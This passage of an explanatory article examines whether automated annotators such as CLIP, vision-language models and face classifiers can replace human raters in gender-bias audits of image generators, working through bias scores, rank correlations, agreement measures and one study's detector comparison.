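# Can automated annotators replace human raters in bias audits of image generators?

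## What a bias audit measures and why it needs labels

An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, race or age, so the generator fills them in, and a pattern appears over many pictures. A bias audit measures that pattern. The auditor generates many images from prompts that mention no social group, labels the people in them, and calculates a score from the labels. Models now do most of the labelling that people used to do, and whether they do it well enough depends a lot on what the auditor wants from the result.

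### One audit from start to finish

In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) audited three open image generators, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. They chose 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and 10 each of activities, objects and places, excluding words like "actress" that already carry a gender. They put each of these 100 words and phrases into the same template, which gave prompts such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". The template includes "one real" to prevent images of crowds and cartoons. They ran every prompt 20 times through each generator, for 6,000 images in all.

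Two annotators then independently marked each image as male, female, low-quality or other. "Low-quality" means that the image gives no basis for a gender label, because it shows nobody, several people, or someone's back. About one image in eight was low-quality. Men appeared in roughly 64% of the images and women in 24%.

The repetition matters because a generator gives a different picture each time it runs the same prompt. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) ran each of four prompts, "a person, photorealistic" and three near-synonyms, 400 times on each of two commercial generators. Over 96% of the people came out white on both generators, but Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced mostly women and GPT Image 1.5 mostly men.

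### What a label records

The labels in these audits describe perceived attributes, meaning what an observer reads from an image, such as apparent gender or skin tone. If the image is a photograph of a real person, a label can be wrong about that person's actual gender or race. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, points out that synthetic individuals have no actual gender identity, and the same goes for race, since a generated face has no ancestry. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, conclude that researchers should let real people state their own gender, but that generated people cannot be misidentified because they do not exist.

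That leaves human perception as the standard. It is also a good standard, because the harm that auditors worry about depends on how viewers perceive the images. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) cites user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is in real life. If nearly all viewers perceive the doctor in a picture as a man, the picture adds to the impression that doctors are men.

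One person's judgment is an unreliable standard, so auditors usually combine the judgments of several human raters, by majority or consensus, into a reference label and judge any other annotator against it. Lyu and colleagues had their two annotators discuss every disagreement, and they moved an image to the low-quality group when the two could not agree. Another team could reasonably have added a third rater and taken a vote. Because raters disagree, the reference label depends partly on the rule used to produce it.

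Some methods do not use labels. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the gender-bias measures in papers from leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. One family of these measures compares images through embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a picture. These methods can detect a stereotyped background or object that a gender label misses, but they cannot produce a finding like "21% of the people were women". A person or an automated annotator has to sort the images into groups and count them to get that figure.

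### From labels to a score

The simplest score is the parity gap, the distance between a group's share of the images and a target share. If 6 of 20 generated doctors look like women, their share is 30%, which is 20 percentage points from a target of 50%. Contreras ran 75 prompts about people at work through 13 commercial generators and found shares of men from 46.7% (Runway's Gen-4) to 73.3% (Recraft V3). With a 50% target, the gaps for those two generators are 3.3 and 23.3 points.

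Smith and colleagues distinguish audits that aim for equal shares, here 50% men, from audits that aim for real-world shares, such as workforce statistics. The choice of target can reverse a finding. In Contreras's stereotypically female professions, men made up 22.5% of the images, which is 27.5 points below an equal share but 5.5 points above the 17.0% average in the US workforce figures that Contreras collected for the same professions. More accurate labels would not determine which target to use. Smith and colleagues also reserve the word "bias" for the measured disparity and "fairness" for a judgment that needs a target and, for a pass-or-fail result, a tolerance around it.

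The parity gap has a more mechanical weakness when the auditor pools all the prompts. A generator that draws only male doctors and only female nurses, in equal numbers, has a gap of zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore use a score from earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, which treats each prompt separately before averaging:

bias score = mean over prompts of |men − women| / (men + women)

Suppose the prompt "doctor" produces 18 images of men and 2 of women, and "nurse" produces 5 of men and 15 of women. The prompts score (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8 and (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5, for a mean of 0.65. Women appear in 17 of the 40 images, or 42.5%, so the pooled parity gap from 50% is only 7.5 points. The score runs from 0, an even split on every prompt, to 1, a single gender on every prompt. For one prompt, it is twice the parity gap, written as a fraction. On the human labels, Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.752,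 Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.730 and Dreamlike scored 0.631.

Because the formula takes the absolute difference, it gives the same score to a generator that produces only male nurses and one that produces only female nurses. For single prompts, Lyu and colleagues keep the sign, so a positive number means more men. For example, 8 men and 12 women give (8 − 12)/20 = −0.2.

Using the absolute difference also affects how many images an audit needs, because random variation can only push the score up from zero. A perfectly even-handed generator, one that in effect tossed a coin for each image, would still score about 0.18 on average with 20 images per prompt and about 0.06 with 200. Detecting a small bias therefore requires labeling many images.

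Companies run audits of this kind on their own products. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) includes an automated one that used prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". As of March 2025, men made up 79% of the people depicted by the company's new image generator, down from 86% for its predecessor, DALL·E 3. The share of prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 attempts rose from 35% to 46%. The later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports automated tests for sexual, violent and other prohibited content, but no demographic shares.

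### Who does the labelling

Crowd workers are people who label images for small payments through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Trained raters work from written guidelines, practise on sample images first, and are often the researchers themselves. Automated annotators include face classifiers such as FairFace, which take a face and output categories such as gender, race and age. CLIP scores how well a text matches an image, so an auditor can give it "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" and take whichever scores higher. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a question and answers in text. Auditors also chain models. Girrbach and colleagues used one model to find each person and crop the picture around them, then asked a VLM for that person's gender, with "female", "male" and "unclear/cannot tell" as the options.

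The third option lets an annotator abstain when an image can't be labeled. Without it, the annotator has to label even an empty room male or female.

Automated labeling is already normal practice. In the catalogue by Luna and colleagues, 28 methods start from the gender of the people in the images. Only two of them used human annotators to label gender, while seven used CLIP.

Human labelling still works for audits of a few thousand images. Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had reviewers sort 2,800 images from DALL·E 3 by gender and race. For *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), four of its authors marked 2,400 images as biased, counter-biased or neutral, with one person per image. Lyu and colleagues say they kept to 100 words because of the effort of labelling. By contrast, for *ContextBias* (2026), Kolli, Emami and colleagues generated 66,240 images and had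 a VLM describe each one on 30 attributes, close to two million judgments, while people checked 1,200 of the images. Girrbach and colleagues generated 3.2 million images from 3,217 prompts. At five seconds an image, one rater would need about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to label those for gender alone. A majority vote would require at least three raters.

Prices are harder to estimate than hours. In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong put the cost of model labels at under 1% of the cost of manual ones. This is a rough guide to current prices, since the work was done in 2024 with the VLM LLaVA-NeXT and photographs of real celebrities. The model's labels agreed with the original human labels 79.5% of the time, so the two sets were not equivalent. Still, with a hundredfold difference in cost, prices could change a lot before human labels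 became cheaper.

*BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark in which a VLM does all the labelling, describes full automation as essential for scale. It also calls automation an approximation that cannot replace an expert on the occasional image that is ambiguous or shows several people.

### Three things "replace" can mean

Someone who says that a model can replace human raters may mean that it gives each image the same label the raters would, that its labels give each generator the same bias score, or only that they rank the generators in the same order, from most to least biased.

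If an automated annotator's labels match those of human raters, its bias scores will match too, and therefore so will its ranking of the generators. But matching scores don't imply matching labels, because errors can cancel. An annotator that mistakes one man for a woman and one woman for a man within the same prompt still gets the right score. A matching ranking doesn't imply matching scores either, since an annotator that inflates every generator's score by the same tenth still ranks them correctly.

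The results an audit must get right depend on how they will be used. A developer who has promised to stay within five percentage points of workforce shares needs correct scores. A customer choosing between generators needs only a correct ranking. Someone who wants to select all the images of women doctors and study how the generator dresses them needs a correct label for each image.

Lyu and colleagues compared several automated annotators with their human labels, and the results diverge in just this way, as four of the annotators show. CLIP-Prob is a version of CLIP that discards images it labels with less than 90% confidence, BLIP-2 is an early VLM, and MiVOLO is a specialised gender classifier. "Correct labels" covers only images that show a clear gender and that the annotator kept.

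| Annotator | Correct labels | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Dreamlike | Same order as people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | – | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 | – |
| CLIP | 95.5% | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 | No |
| CLIP-Prob | 98.2% | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 | No |
| BLIP-2 | 96.6% | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.662 | Yes |
| MiVOLO | 94.0% | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.613 | Yes |

CLIP-Prob has the best labels in the table but the least accurate bias scores. It reaches 98.2% by keeping only 19% of the clear images, and the ones it keeps are more skewed than the ones it drops. Its score for Dreamlike is 27% too high, which moves Dreamlike from least biased of the three generators to second place. BLIP-2 ranks the generators correctly, but all its scores are too high. Plain CLIP, the popular choice, swaps the top two, although their human scores are close enough that this is a minor error.

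MiVOLO has the lowest label accuracy of the four annotators, but its scores are the closest to the human ones. Its overall score for Stable Diffusion XL is off by less than 1%. On individual prompts for that generator, however, its signed score differs from the human one by an average of 0.158 on a scale from −1 to 1, so much of the overall accuracy comes from errors that cancel out. An auditor could rely on the overall score, but the score for a single prompt such as "lawyer" might well be wrong.

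Evidence for one kind of replacement therefore does not carry over to another. Girrbach and colleagues checked their VLM on a separate set of human-labelled images and found 228 of 229 correct, which is strong evidence that it labels similar images accurately. Contreras had one human rater check 140 of the generated images, and the rater agreed with the model on 135 (96.4%). At that rate, the rater and model would disagree on two or three of the 75 images from a typical generator. That would barely affect the main finding, since men appeared in 93.0% of the images for stereotypically male professions and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. But a few disputed labels matter a lot for the ranking of generators, where Alibaba's Wan 2.2 Flash is ahead of xAI's Grok 2 by a single image.

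## How Spearman's correlation measures agreement, and what it leaves out

A customer choosing between image generators needs an automated annotator that ranks them from most to least biased in the same order as people do. Spearman's rank correlation, or rho, measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Rho compares only the order, so an annotator can reach 0.9 or more while its bias scores are badly wrong. Researchers nonetheless often cite a high rho as evidence that an annotator can replace human raters.

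### Calculating rho

Suppose an auditor generates images for six occupations, and human raters and a model each work out the share of women in every set.

| Occupation | Women, people's labels | Women, model's labels | Rank, people | Rank, model | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 15% | 5% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 30% | 35% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 45% | 40% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
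| E | 70% | 60% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 90% | 95% | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The auditor ranks the occupations once on each set of figures, then takes the difference d between the two ranks of each occupation. With n items and no ties, the formula is

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences sum to 2, so rho = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. If the model had reversed the human order, the sum would have been 70, the maximum for six items, and rho would have been 1 − 420/210 = −1.

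Only the swap of A and B lowers rho here. The model is also 10 points too low on E, but E keeps its rank, so that error doesn't affect rho. Swapping any other two neighbours in the ranking instead would also give 0.943, whether the human raters put them one point apart or 25.

The short formula assumes that no two items tie. Audits produce many ties, because 20 images per prompt allow only 21 different shares. The auditor then gives tied items the average of the ranks they would have filled, and calculates an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks:

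rho = Σ(R − R̄)(S − S̄) / √(Σ(R − R̄)² × Σ(S − S̄)²)

R and S are an item's ranks in the two lists, and R̄ and S̄ are the mean ranks. Without ties, both formulas give the same answer, and a single tie makes them differ only slightly. If the model's figure had been 35% women for both C and D, each would get rank 3.5, and the two formulas would give 0.928 and 0.929.

Many ties can make the short formula badly misleading. If a generator draws almost only men, people might find a few women only in the images of F, while the model finds a few only in the images of A. Each list then has five occupations at rank 3 and one at rank 6. The short formula gives 0.49, which looks like moderate agreement. The full formula gives −0.20, which makes more sense because the two sources disagree about the only occupation that stands out. If one source gives every occupation the same share, rho is undefined because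 the full formula divides by zero.

### The right order with the wrong bias

If every figure from the model were halved, to 5, 2.5, 17.5, 20, 30 and 47.5% women, the ranks would stay the same and rho would still be 0.943. But the average share of women would fall from 40.8% to 20.4%, compared with 42.5% on the human labels. Measured against a target of 50%, the parity gap would be 7.5 points on the human labels, 9.2 on the model's original labels and 29.6 on the halved figures. Occupation F, which people see as 90% women, would look almost balanced. An annotator that mistook half the women in each occupation for men would produce this kind of error, so a large error on one group can leave the ranking unchanged.

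Something similar happened with real images in *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether generators fall back on stereotypes when a prompt leaves an attribute open, such as the mover's gender in "a mover helping with relocation". VLMs scored the images from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (extremely stereotypical). On one set of prompts, the VLM Qwen3-VL gave four generators average scores between 2.87 and 3.29. InternVL3, a VLM from another family, gave them scores about half as high, between 1.36 and 1.68. It still put the same two generators on top and swapped only the bottom two, so rho was 0.80. Dai and colleagues therefore compare only rankings between these two models.

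### What the ranks refer to

An auditor can calculate rho over images, prompts, types of bias or generators, and the same labels can give a different value for each. Over images, rho measures whether people and the model put single pictures in the same order. This is useful for graded labels, such as skin tone or a 0–5 rating, but if the only labels are "man" and "woman", nearly all the images tie. Over prompts, rho measures whether they agree on which occupations come out most female, and over generators, whether they agree on which product is most biased. A high value over generators is weak evidence of agreement on single images, because errors can cancel when the labels are combined for each generator.

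Averaging before ranking usually raises rho, because random errors partly cancel. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) shows the effect on a task unrelated to bias. Human annotators and GPT-4o used a 100-point scale to score the same 120 answers about scientific figures, written by four VLMs. Rho was 0.58 across the 120 answers and 0.80 across the four models' average scores. In both cases, GPT-4o's scores averaged 15 points below the human scores. The shortfall varied from 9.4 points for one model to 25.6 for another, so adding 15 points to each would not have corrected the scores.

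A larger comparison in IMPLICIT-Bench uses labels instead of scores. Each stereotype has two opposing attributes, such as "man" and "woman" for the mover. Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 each labeled three images per neutral prompt, all generated by Qwen-Image, with the stereotypical attribute, its opposite or "neither". Dai and colleagues then ranked the stereotypes by how often each VLM found them. Rho between the two VLMs was 0.74 across 1,830 stereotypes and 0.91 across 11 broader types of bias, such as gender, age and religion.

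Yet Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5% of the neutral images and GPT-5.4 in only 37.0%, so only Qwen3-VL's labels support the claim that most of the images are stereotyped. Most of the difference arises because GPT-5.4 answered "neither" more often, for 59.6% of the neutral images against 42.0% for Qwen3-VL. The two models chose opposite attributes for only 0.8% of images. A rho of 0.91 doesn't reveal the 15-point difference in the result. It also can't show which VLM is closer to people, since it compares only the models with each other. Dai and colleagues checked their VLMs' 0–5 scores against human raters separately.

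Ties limit what the 0.74 correlation can show. With three images per prompt, a stereotype can appear in none, one, two or all of them, so 1,830 stereotypes share four possible values. Qwen3-VL found 765 of them in all three images and 667 in none, so its scores don't rank the stereotypes within either group.

Rho also depends on which quantity the auditor ranks. Dai and colleagues compared how two VLMs, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, order the types of bias on the same subset of prompts. Rho was 0.84 when they ranked the types by how clearly each VLM's scores separated images meant to show the stereotype from images meant to show its opposite. It was only 0.42 when they ranked the types by how far the neutral images leaned towards the stereotype. The second quantity is closer to what a bias audit measures, so an auditor who reported only the first would overstate how well the VLMs agree for the purposes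 of an audit.

### How many items a ranking needs

Lyu and colleagues had only three generators, which can be ordered in six ways, so an annotator that ordered them at random would match the human order one time in six. BLIP-2 and MiVOLO matched the human order, which gives each a rho of 1, but this is weak evidence that either would rank other generators correctly. CLIP and CLIP-Prob each swapped two neighbouring generators, which gives each a rho of 0.5, the highest value below 1 that is possible with three items. They have the same rho even though CLIP's mistake was minor and CLIP-Prob's was serious.

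With four items, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect order gives a correlation of 0.80, the value for the generators in IMPLICIT-Bench and for the models in the study of scientific figures. Four of the 24 possible orders score at least that high, so the chance that a random order does so is again one in six. By the usual 5% standard, only a perfect order of four items would count as better than chance.

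Statistical significance is easy to reach with a large sample, so it is weak evidence of quality. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, a rho as high as 0.58 over 120 answers had a probability below one in a hundred billion of arising by chance. This rules out random scoring by GPT-4o, but random scoring was unlikely anyway. A confidence interval around rho is more useful. For the two VLMs in IMPLICIT-Bench, the 95% interval over 1,830 stereotypes runs from 0.71 to 0.76. For the correlation of 0.91 over 11 types of bias, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.7 to 0.98, so this higher correlation is less certain.

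*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the most careful comparisons of human and model rankings. It tests prompt following (whether an image shows what the prompt asked for) rather than bias. Five people and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 1,200 items, 120 for each of ten generators. Each item paired an image with one requirement that the image either met or didn't. The majority vote of the five people became the reference label.

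Spearman's rho between the human and model rankings of the generators was 0.96, with a 95% interval of 0.89 to 0.99. Seven of the ten generators had the same place in both rankings. The other three had human scores of 87.5, 85.8 and 84.2%, a spread of four items out of 120, so the model misordered only generators that people scored almost equally. The model still disagreed with the human majority on 168 items, or 14%. It rejected 95 images that people accepted and accepted 73 that they rejected. These disagreements partly cancelled out, so the average score differed by a net 22 items, or 1.8 points.

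The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues calculated it by resampling their prompts 10,000 times and recalculating rho each time, always with the same ten generators. Those generators ranged from 60.8% to 94.2% on the human labels. Ten closely matched generators would be harder to put in order, and rho would probably be lower even if the model's judgments were just as accurate. Similarly, if the auditor in the six-occupation example keeps only A, B and C, rho drops from 0.943 to 0.5, even though the model's labels haven't changed. This makes it hard to compare rho values from different audits.

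Wang and colleagues also tested how many human-labelled items a stable ranking needs. They drew 500 smaller samples of each size from the 1,200 items, then compared the ranking from each sample's human labels with the ranking from all the human labels and with the model's ranking.

| Items labelled by people | Mean rho with the full human ranking | 95% of samples | Mean rho with the model's ranking |
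|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.13–0.91 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 0.83 | 0.62–0.97 | 0.82 |
| 600 | 0.90 | 0.74–0.99 | 0.89 |
| 800 | 0.93 | 0.81–0.99 | 0.92 |

With 100 items, human labels reproduce the full human ranking poorly, because each generator gets only about ten yes-or-no answers. The model's ranking does almost as well as the full human ranking at every sample size, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the small sample. An auditor who labelled 100 images and found a rho of 0.57 might blame the model, even though a flawless annotator would have scored about the same. Comparing human and model labels on the same images reduces this problem, because chance variation in which images are drawn then affects both rankings.

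Wang and colleagues suggest 600 to 800 items for a set-up like theirs, or 3,000 to 4,000 judgments with five people per item. A bias audit could need more or fewer, depending on how far apart its generators are. In Contreras's audit, with 75 images per generator, chance alone can move a generator's share of men by several points, so some of the 13 places would probably change on a second run even if every label were correct.

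Intervals around a very high rho need some care, because rho can take only certain values when there are few items. Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues (2026) report a rho of 0.983 between human and automated rankings of nine generators in *TEXTCANVASBENCH*, a benchmark for images that contain a lot of text. At that value, the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring generators, and the next possible value is 1. The upper limit of their 95% interval, 0.950 to 0.983, equals the estimate. Like the interval in UniGenBench++, it reflects the choice of prompts and treats the set of generators as fixed.

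Even when many items are ranked, rho can be fairly high despite a large error in the rank of one item. Wang and colleagues ranked 35 generators once on English prompts and once on Chinese ones. Rho between the two rankings was 0.75, but one generator moved by 20 places. If two annotators' rankings differed like this in a bias audit, the company behind that generator would have good reason to object.

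### Other measures of agreement

Pearson's r is the ordinary correlation, calculated on the figures instead of their ranks. A high r means the points lie close to a straight line, but any upward-sloping line will do, so halving all the model's figures or adding ten points to each leaves r unchanged. *GUI-GenBench* (2026), which tests generated images of software screens, found an r of 0.96 to 0.99 between VLM scores and the average of four human experts' scores, but warns that this does not show that the scores themselves agree.

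In practice r and rho are often close. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a test of how well generators follow visual instructions, reports both for 168 images. GPT-5's scores correlated with human ratings at r = 0.78 and rho = 0.75, and human raters correlated with one another at 0.80 and 0.78. Reporting both coefficients adds little when they are this close. The correlations between human raters are more useful, because they show that GPT-5 did almost as well as another person would have.

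Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that both sources put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Six occupations make 15 pairs, and the model reverses one of them, so tau = (14 − 1)/15 = 0.867. Tau is usually lower than rho on the same data, as with the human and Gemini rankings in UniGenBench++ (tau 0.91, rho 0.96), so a tau of 0.7 may reflect better agreement than a rho of 0.75.

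The share of pairs ranked in the same order is also easier to picture than rho. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), which tests image quality, rho between a VLM and human raters ranged from 0.57 to 0.70 across four criteria. The matching pairwise accuracy was 0.74 to 0.79, so the VLM got roughly one pair in four or five wrong. *ImagenWorld* also reports the average signed difference, which showed that the VLM was too lenient on visual flaws such as unreadable text, something a correlation can't reveal.

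Cohen's kappa works on category labels for single images. It corrects the observed agreement for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older VLM in UniGenBench++, shows why agreement needs to be corrected for chance. It agreed with the human majority on 76% of the items, but people accepted 82.7% of them, so an annotator that accepted everything would have agreed more often. The model accepted 80%, so chance agreement is 0.827 × 0.80 + 0.173 × 0.20 = 0.696, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.696)/(1 − 0.696) = 0.21, which is poor. The same labels still ranked the ten generators with a rho of 0.90, because the errors did not raise or lower particular generators' scores enough to change the order much. Gemini's kappa was more than twice as high, at 0.53, but its rho was only 0.06 higher, at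 0.96. The weaker annotator might therefore be good enough to rank generators, but not to pick out individual images.

Kappa between models can also mislead. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) studies the cultural values that generated images convey in different languages. People and three VLMs compared 60 pairs of images and judged which image in each pair showed stronger evidence of a value. The VLMs agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.55, but their majority agreed with the human majority at only 0.15. People answered "About the same" for 30 pairs and the VLMs for 5. Because the VLMs all tended to pick one image, they agreed with each other more than with people. On the simpler question of whether a value was present, the automated labels reached a kappa of 0.65 with human reviewers, so the study's score uses only presence.

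Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with any number of raters and with missing labels. It can also give small disagreements less weight than large ones. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues used it to measure agreement among their human raters, three of whom scored each image on a five-point scale. Values ranged from 0.62 for layout and style to 0.78 for the shapes of letters, both on English prompts. Because alpha treats all raters as interchangeable, it does not identify which rater is wrong.

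The simplest measure is mean absolute error, the average difference between the two sets of figures, ignoring sign. For the six occupations it is 6.7 percentage points, and after the halving it is 22.1.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Six occupations | Model's figures halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | Items in a different order | Wrong levels, and errors too small to change a rank | 0.943 | 0.943 |
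| Pearson's r | Departures from a straight-line relation | A constant offset or a change of scale | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Kendall's tau | The balance of matching and reversed pairs | Wrong levels, and the size of the gap within a reversed pair | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Cohen's kappa | Different labels on the same image, beyond chance | Which group the errors fall on, and whether they cancel in the score | Needs image labels | Needs image labels |
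| Krippendorff's alpha (for numbers) | Differences in level as well as order | The direction of the error, and which source is wrong | 0.975 | 0.514 |
| Mean absolute error | The typical size of the error | Its direction, and whether the order survives | 6.7 points | 22.1 points |

For an audit that has to report a bias score, the signed error in that score is the most direct check, and none of the correlations can replace it. In the original example, the signed errors average −1.7 points, so the model's overall share of women is nearly right even though its figure for a typical occupation is off by 6.7 points. After the halving, the average signed error is −22.1 points, because no occupation's share is too high any more and so no positive errors offset the negative ones.

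### What bias audits report

Few bias audits appear to report rho between an automated annotator's labels and human labels. The high values above come from tests of prompt following, image quality and text rendering. They show that an annotator can make errors on single images and still rank generators well, but Wang and colleagues say that their scores do not certify fairness. These tests were not designed to find errors that always fall on the same group, which are a particular danger in a bias audit.

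Percentage agreement is more common. Contreras used it, as did *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which audited images of objects instead of people. Choi and colleagues asked generators for products such as a "car for women" or a "laptop for elderly" users, and a VLM labelled the colour, shape and style. One author checked 1,040 of these labels and agreed with 92.3%. To test whether the choice of VLM mattered, the team repeated part of the audit with two others and compared the bias scores using Pearson's r, which was between 0.86 and 0.90 for each pair of VLMs. The paper also reports a rho of 0.37, but this measures how consistent the generators' defaults are across models and kinds of object, not whether the VLM's labels match a person's.

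In another audit, Dai and colleagues compared their VLMs with people using Pearson's r and mean absolute error. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) had GPT-4o and two people label the gender, ethnicity and apparent age of the people in its images, then used a chi-squared test to judge whether the labels were equivalent. This test checks for a difference and can miss a real one when the sample is small, so a result of "no significant difference" does not prove that the labels are equivalent.

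*MineTheGap* (2025) uses rho to validate a bias score against US labour statistics. It ranks professions by how one-sided their real workforce is, so hairdressers (92.4% women) come just above carpet installers (92.3% men). It finds a positive correlation between this ranking and the ranking by bias score. This tests whether the generator's stereotypes follow the job market. A perfectly accurate annotator would get a low rho if the generator exaggerated the gender imbalance in some professions and reduced it in others, while an annotator that missed half the women in every picture could still get a high one.

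## How an automated annotator works and where its errors enter

An automated annotator usually finds the people in an image, discards images that show nobody clearly, chooses a label or abstains, merges labels that mean the same thing, and counts the results. Published accuracy figures mostly describe the choice of label, which for gender is often the most reliable step. Errors before or after that step can make a bias score badly wrong even when nearly all the labels are right.

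### Finding the person

Face classifiers such as FairFace look for a face before they label anything, and MiVOLO looks for a whole body. Plain CLIP compares the entire picture with each description without first locating a person, so a bystander or the background can affect the result.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in LAION-400M, a collection of web images that developers use to train image models. For this step, their detector drew 277 million boxes around people. One person checked 200 images and found no errors in 82.5% of them, a box around something that wasn't a person in 10%, and a missed person in 7.5%. Girrbach and colleagues had deliberately set the detector to miss as few people as possible, which is sensible because a later step can discard a false box but can't recover a missed person.

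They then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, 28% of the total, because automated gender labels became unreliable below that size. A size limit prevents bad guesses, but it also leaves small figures out of the count. If a generator tends to put women in the background of its office scenes, the limit will lower their measured share even if every remaining label is correct.

When an image shows several people, the annotator has to label the right one. *BiasIG* ruled out traditional face classifiers because they can confuse the main subject with a crowd in the background. But FairFace, one such classifier, did well in the study by Lyu and colleagues, probably in part because their prompts asked for one person. The right detector depends on the images in the audit.

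### Seven detectors on the same 6,000 images

Earlier papers had reported that CLIP and BLIP-2 matched human gender labels 98% or 99% of the time. Lyu and colleagues tested whether such high agreement meant accurate bias scores by running seven automated annotators, which they call detectors, on the 6,000 images they had labelled by hand.

Three of the researchers agreed on guidelines after looking at 150 random images, and two annotators then labelled the full set separately. Their labels were fairly consistent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. In the final labels, 12.48% of the images, about 750, were in the low-quality group, where no gender is readable. The share was 18.3% for Stable Diffusion XL, 12.0% for Dreamlike and 7.2% for Stable Diffusion 3.

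The detectors treat these unreadable images in different ways:

- CLIP labels every image "male" or "female".
- CLIP-Prob discards images without a face, then any image on which CLIP is less than 90% confident.
- CLIP-Uncertain discards images that match "object" better than "person". It then adds a third description, a person of uncertain gender, and discards the images that match it best.
- BLIP-2 answers a question about whether the person looks male or female. It has no filter, but sometimes gives no usable answer.
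- FairFace and Face++, a commercial service, discard images in which they find no face.
- MiVOLO discards images in which it finds no person.

The table shows the results and those of CLIP-Enhance, a detector that Lyu and colleagues built afterwards. Accuracy covers only the readable images that each detector kept. The last column is Spearman's rho between the detector and human rankings of the three generators.

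| Detector | Readable images kept | Unreadable images discarded | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Largest error in a bias score | Rho (n = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% | −8.8% | 0.5 |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | +27.0% | 0.5 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% | +13.8% | 1 |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% | +5.9% | 1 |
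| Face++ | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% | −5.9% | – |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% | −2.9% | 1 |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% | −5.6% | 1 |
| CLIP-Enhance | 97.5% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 92.4% | −1.2% | 1 |

Face++ has no rho because it returned no bias score for Stable Diffusion 3.

CLIP does not filter out unreadable images, and it scored all three generators too low, by 8.8% for Stable Diffusion XL, 4.9% for Dreamlike and 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 3. The generators rank in the same order by share of unreadable images. These images probably pull the score towards zero because CLIP's guesses on them are more evenly split between men and women than its labels on clear images. Stable Diffusion XL has the most unreadable images, so its score falls furthest and ends up below that of Stable Diffusion 3. This swap reduces CLIP's rho to 0.5.

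A perfect rho over three generators means little, as CLIP-Uncertain shows. Its accuracy is 96.47% on men and 37.38% on women, so it labels most of the women it keeps as men. It still ranks the generators correctly, with bias scores of 0.813, 0.764 and 0.718 against human scores of 0.752, 0.730 and 0.631, which gives it the same perfect rho as FairFace. The bias score helps to hide the problem because it ignores direction. All three generators drew only women for "housekeeper", and an annotator that called them all men would still get the correct score of 1.

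The errors are much easier to see on single prompts. Dreamlike generates the most women of the three models. On its images, CLIP-Uncertain's signed score, which runs from −1 to 1, was off by an average of 0.532 per prompt, while FairFace's was off by 0.108.

### How accurate labels produced an inflated score

CLIP-Prob is 98.2% accurate, but it overstates Dreamlike's bias by 26.95% because it keeps only 19.06% of the readable images. Most of the error seems to come from having too few images left to count. CLIP may also assign its highest confidence scores to stereotypical pictures, so that the filter removes the exceptions.

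CLIP-Prob discarded 4,244 readable images and kept about 1,000. The study has 300 combinations of prompt and generator, so on average just over three of the original 20 images remain for each. If a prompt produced 14 men and 6 women, its score would be (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. With only three images left, the score is 1 if all three people have the same gender and 1/3 otherwise. If the three are selected at random, it averages 0.56 rather than 0.4.

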